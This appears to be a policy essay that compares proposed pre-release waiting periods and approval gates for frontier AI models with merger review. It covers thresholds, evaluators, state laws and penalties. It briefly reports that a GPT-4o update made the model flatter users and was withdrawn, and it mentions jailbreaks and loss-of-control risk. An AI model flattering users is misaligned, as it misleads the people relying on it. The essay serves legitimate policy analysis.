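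Pricing a deal just below the reporting threshold is harder when outsiders can see the price. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) studied purchases of publicly traded companies and found no cluster of deals below the threshold. But the unreported mergers still led to less research spending and fewer patents than slightly larger deals that companies had to report.

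A law on AI models could have both problems. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer's own report of how much compute it used for training, so that figure, like the price of a private company, is easier to adjust than audited revenue. And even if no developer games a compute threshold, a dangerous model might fall below it.

### Starting the clock and setting its length

The waiting period for a merger starts only when the filing is complete. The equivalent for a model would be the day testers have the documents they need and can use the version the company plans to release, including its filters and tools. If registration alone started the waiting period, a company could let it run out while arguing about access.

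A rule that requires more information before the waiting period starts can lengthen the total delay without changing the official waiting period. In February 2025 the merger agencies introduced a form that required more information. Akin thinks companies then needed longer to prepare their filings, which postponed the start of the 30-day waiting period. A federal court threw out the form a year later.

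Repairs need a separate rule, because developers might otherwise leave faults unfixed to avoid restarting the wait. The law could extend the wait by only the days testers need to check the repair and rerun any tests it might have affected.

No single waiting period suits every fault, and one long enough to catch the faults that take longest to find would, by some measures, use up most of the American lead. Merger review handles a similar problem by imposing a short wait on all the deals it covers and a longer one on a few.

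Anthropic proposed another approach in June 2026. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would have developers hire a qualified outside evaluator, and an agency could treat it as a violation if the evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access". That standard could adapt as models change, unlike a number in a statute. But companies and regulators would argue about what counts as sufficient, and an evaluator who wants to be hired again may not complain. A fixed minimum of 20 business days, with a right for the evaluator to ask for more, would avoid some of those arguments.

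### What the testers need

A legislature also has to decide what must happen during the wait. Anthropic's framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could ask questions. It could publish its disagreements but would keep trade secrets and security details confidential.

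A developer that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself. This would remove the conflict of interest, but CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a budget of only $15 million a year.

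A government that mandates a waiting period should also fund the testers. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, urges Congress to raise CAISI's annual budget to at least $100 million. The hypothetical company with $60 billion in revenue lost about $8 million in sales for each day it held back a model, so 13 days of its losses would cover that budget for a year.

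Sexton would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before the public. Project Glasswing is the best evidence for this.

### A fixed wait or an approval gate

Sexton's main proposal is an approval gate, which would keep a frontier model off the market if it fails a review. He argues that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them. The argument is strong if the review works, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a 30-day wait. A gate also gives developers a reason to look for faults early, since they can't release a dangerous model just by waiting a fixed number of days.

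Sexton also argues that Washington already controls releases, but without clear rules. The government forced Fable 5 offline after a report of one jailbreak, and he thinks politics may have played a part. A law with published criteria would at least treat companies alike.

A gate needs someone to decide what counts as safe, however, whereas a fixed wait only requires officials to check a date. There is no agreed test for loss of control, but officials can enforce a wait without one. They also have little room to favour one company over another. Companies can plan around the date, and none loses its place in the market by testing for the full period. A legislature that distrusts its regulators, or doubts that anyone can yet recognise a safe model, could reasonably prefer a wait.

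Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years to act and that a future administration could abuse power over releases. He therefore wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be reversible where possible.

One of Anthropic's options would limit the same power differently, by letting an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency might also have to ask a court to impose the penalty. It could fine the company, ban it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. These powers mostly punish violations rather than require approval before release, so the first dangerous model may already be on the market when the agency acts.

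Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Anthropic's thresholds weaken that charge because they would exempt most start-ups. They would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. However, a start-up that grew past those limits would take on the burden of complying just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

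### A reviewer who can't say no

OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, gives the reviewer much less power. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block the launch. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

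Khan argued on June 18, 2026, that this plan would be weakest when it was needed most, because models would be released unchecked if CAISI were overloaded. She calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". She proposes either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

Merger review offers some support for her worry. Reported deals more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and 2021, from 1,637 to 3,520, but Second Requests rose only from 48 to 66. A staff shortage is at least as likely an explanation as the extra deals being less concerning than usual.

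Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and receives three. Under OpenAI's default, one model in three would go out without a complete evaluation. If models had to stay off the market until CAISI finished, the backlog would grow by one a month, and after a year a new model would wait six months. Neither result would be acceptable for long, so changing the default can't make up for too few testers.

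OpenAI's plan would still put some pressure on developers. They would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded, and they could still be liable for severe harm. Federal agencies couldn't use a frontier system that had never had a recognised safety evaluation, so a company that released a model after a missed deadline would still want CAISI to finish its evaluation. Khan grants that the plan avoids creating a single government censor, and thinks publicity and liability are enough for most risks. They aren't enough for the worst risks, because a lawsuit can't undo harm such as an epidemic.

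### California and New York

Current state laws require less than any of these plans. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, part of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. It does not require any wait between the report and the launch.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that large developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and New York copied these requirements from California.

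Neither law requires a waiting period. A legislature could create one by replacing "before, or concurrently with" with "at least 30 days before". Outside experts could then read the report and object before the launch, much as FDA reviewers read a company's existing data before a first human trial. They couldn't test the model, and no one would have to act on their objections. Still, the change would be small, and it might have given critics time to press Anthropic about the assessment that Apollo Research declined to give for Claude Opus 4.6.

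Illinois has gone further on checking models, but not on when they can be released. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of frontier models. A company that finishes a model every 60 days would release about six between audits.

### Early release and urgent fixes

If every model has to wait 30 days, harmless ones lose the most. Early release could reduce that loss, but officials can stop granting it if the rule leaves the decision entirely to them. Merger agencies used to grant 73 to 81% of requests to end a wait early. They granted only 29% in fiscal 2025, when the practice was still suspended for the first several months.

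Allowing early release also weakens one of the best arguments for a wait. If a model can go on sale as soon as the tests are finished, companies will push testers to finish quickly, and the pressure to rush will return. One compromise would allow early release only after a minimum of, say, 10 days, and only if testers had completed every required test and had no open questions.

A waiting rule needs a faster path for urgent fixes. Merger law shortens the wait to 15 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales, where delay can ruin a deal. Even 15 days would have been far too long when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A law could let a developer return to an earlier approved version, or add a restriction, without any wait. Other security fixes could go out immediately if the developer gave the reviewer the new version the same day. The reviewer would check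 that the fix didn't include a major upgrade.

### Use inside the company

A merger waiting period delays the buyer's control of the business as well as the formal signing. In 2021 the oil company EP Energy let two others that were buying it, XCL and Verdun, take over important parts of its daily business before the wait had ended. Regulators call this gun jumping, and the three companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty. The AI equivalent would be to use a model for ordinary work while officially holding it back for testing.

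Most of the plans above would allow that. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and so does the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors periodically review internal deployments. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those it sells. None of these measures would make a company wait before using its own model internally.

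### Penalties

A company that completes a merger before its waiting period ends faces a fine of up to $53,088 a day, which would hardly matter to a large AI developer. The hypothetical company that loses $8 million in sales for each day of waiting would pay less than 1% of that in fines if it released its model before the wait ended. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, which makes more sense. A ban on releasing the next model would probably deter a developer even more.

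The rule also has to punish developers who give false information, since testers rely on what developers tell them. In January 2025 the Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings. The case is still in court, and the maximum penalty is over $650 million.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the main proposals and laws on the features that differ most. Merger review is in the first row for comparison.

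| Rule | Minimum wait | Who can stop it | If nobody decides in time | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | 30 days, unless the agencies end it early | A court, at an agency's request | The merger may go ahead | The buyer can't take control early |
| annawang's hold | 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | The hold itself gives nobody this power | Internal use may begin | Only safety testing |
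| AI Futures Project's lag | 9 months | The lag itself gives nobody this power | Research use may begin | Anything except AI research |
| Amodei's November plan | 60 to 90 days | An agency could extend the wait | Research use may begin | No work on successors |
| Hassabis's later phase | None | A standards body, by failing the model | The model stays off the US market | Allowed |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Nobody | The developer may release | Allowed |
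| OpenAI's blueprint | None | Nobody | The developer may release | Allowed, with periodic assessments |
| Sexton's vetting | None | CAISI or a licensed auditor | Left open | Allowed |
| Anthropic's framework | None | An agency or a court, on listed grounds | The developer may release | Allowed, but risk reports must cover it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | Nobody | The developer may release | Allowed, with a published risk framework |

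The plans that impose a real wait don't clearly give anyone the power to refuse a release when the wait ends, and the plans that create this power set no minimum wait. Congress could combine a minimum wait with the power to refuse, as it did for mergers.

### A flaw on day 20

Suppose a law imposes a 30-day hold, and on day 20 a tester finds what looks like a serious flaw. The developer needs 15 days to repair it and the tester needs another five to check the repair, so the model won't be ready until day 40. If the finding is a false alarm, establishing that also takes until day 40.

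Society loses 1 unit for each day of delay after day 30 and 5 units for each day the flawed model is on the market. The table shows the result under three defaults if the developer releases the model as soon as the law allows.

| What happens on day 30 | Release | Cost if the flaw is real | Cost if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | Day 30 | 50 | 0 |
| The reviewer extends the hold by up to 30 days and clears the model promptly | Day 40 | 10 | 10 |
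| The reviewer extends the hold, then says nothing more | Day 60 | 30 | 30 |
| The model stays forbidden until the reviewer clears it, and the reviewer is prompt | Day 40 | 10 | 10 |
| The model stays forbidden, and the reviewer takes until day 100 | Day 100 | 70 | 70 |

With a prompt reviewer, the extension and the gate have the same result. Both are better than leaving the decision to the developer if there is more than a 20% chance that the flaw is real, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. With a slow reviewer, the extension is still better if the chance is above 60%, but the gate is worse even if the flaw is certain, because waiting 60 extra days for a repaired model is worse than ten days with the flawed one.

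The answer changes if the developer publishes the weights, because a repair on day 40 doesn't fix copies people have already downloaded. If the flaw is real and those copies stay in use for a year, releasing on day 30 causes a loss of 5 × 365 = 1,825. Even the slow gate, which causes a loss of 70, is then justified if the chance that the flaw is real is at least about 4%. A law could therefore use a limited extension for models that a company can withdraw and an approval gate for published weights.

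These defaults matter when the developer thinks the finding is minor and the reviewer disagrees. They make no difference if the developer would hold the model until day 40 anyway, as OpenAI might well have done after it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra. The reviewer also has to hear about the finding in time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give licensed auditors 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. If an auditor found the flaw on day 20, the secretary would know by day 23 and have a week to act before a launch on day 30. If the auditor found it on day 29, the report could arrive two days after the launch.
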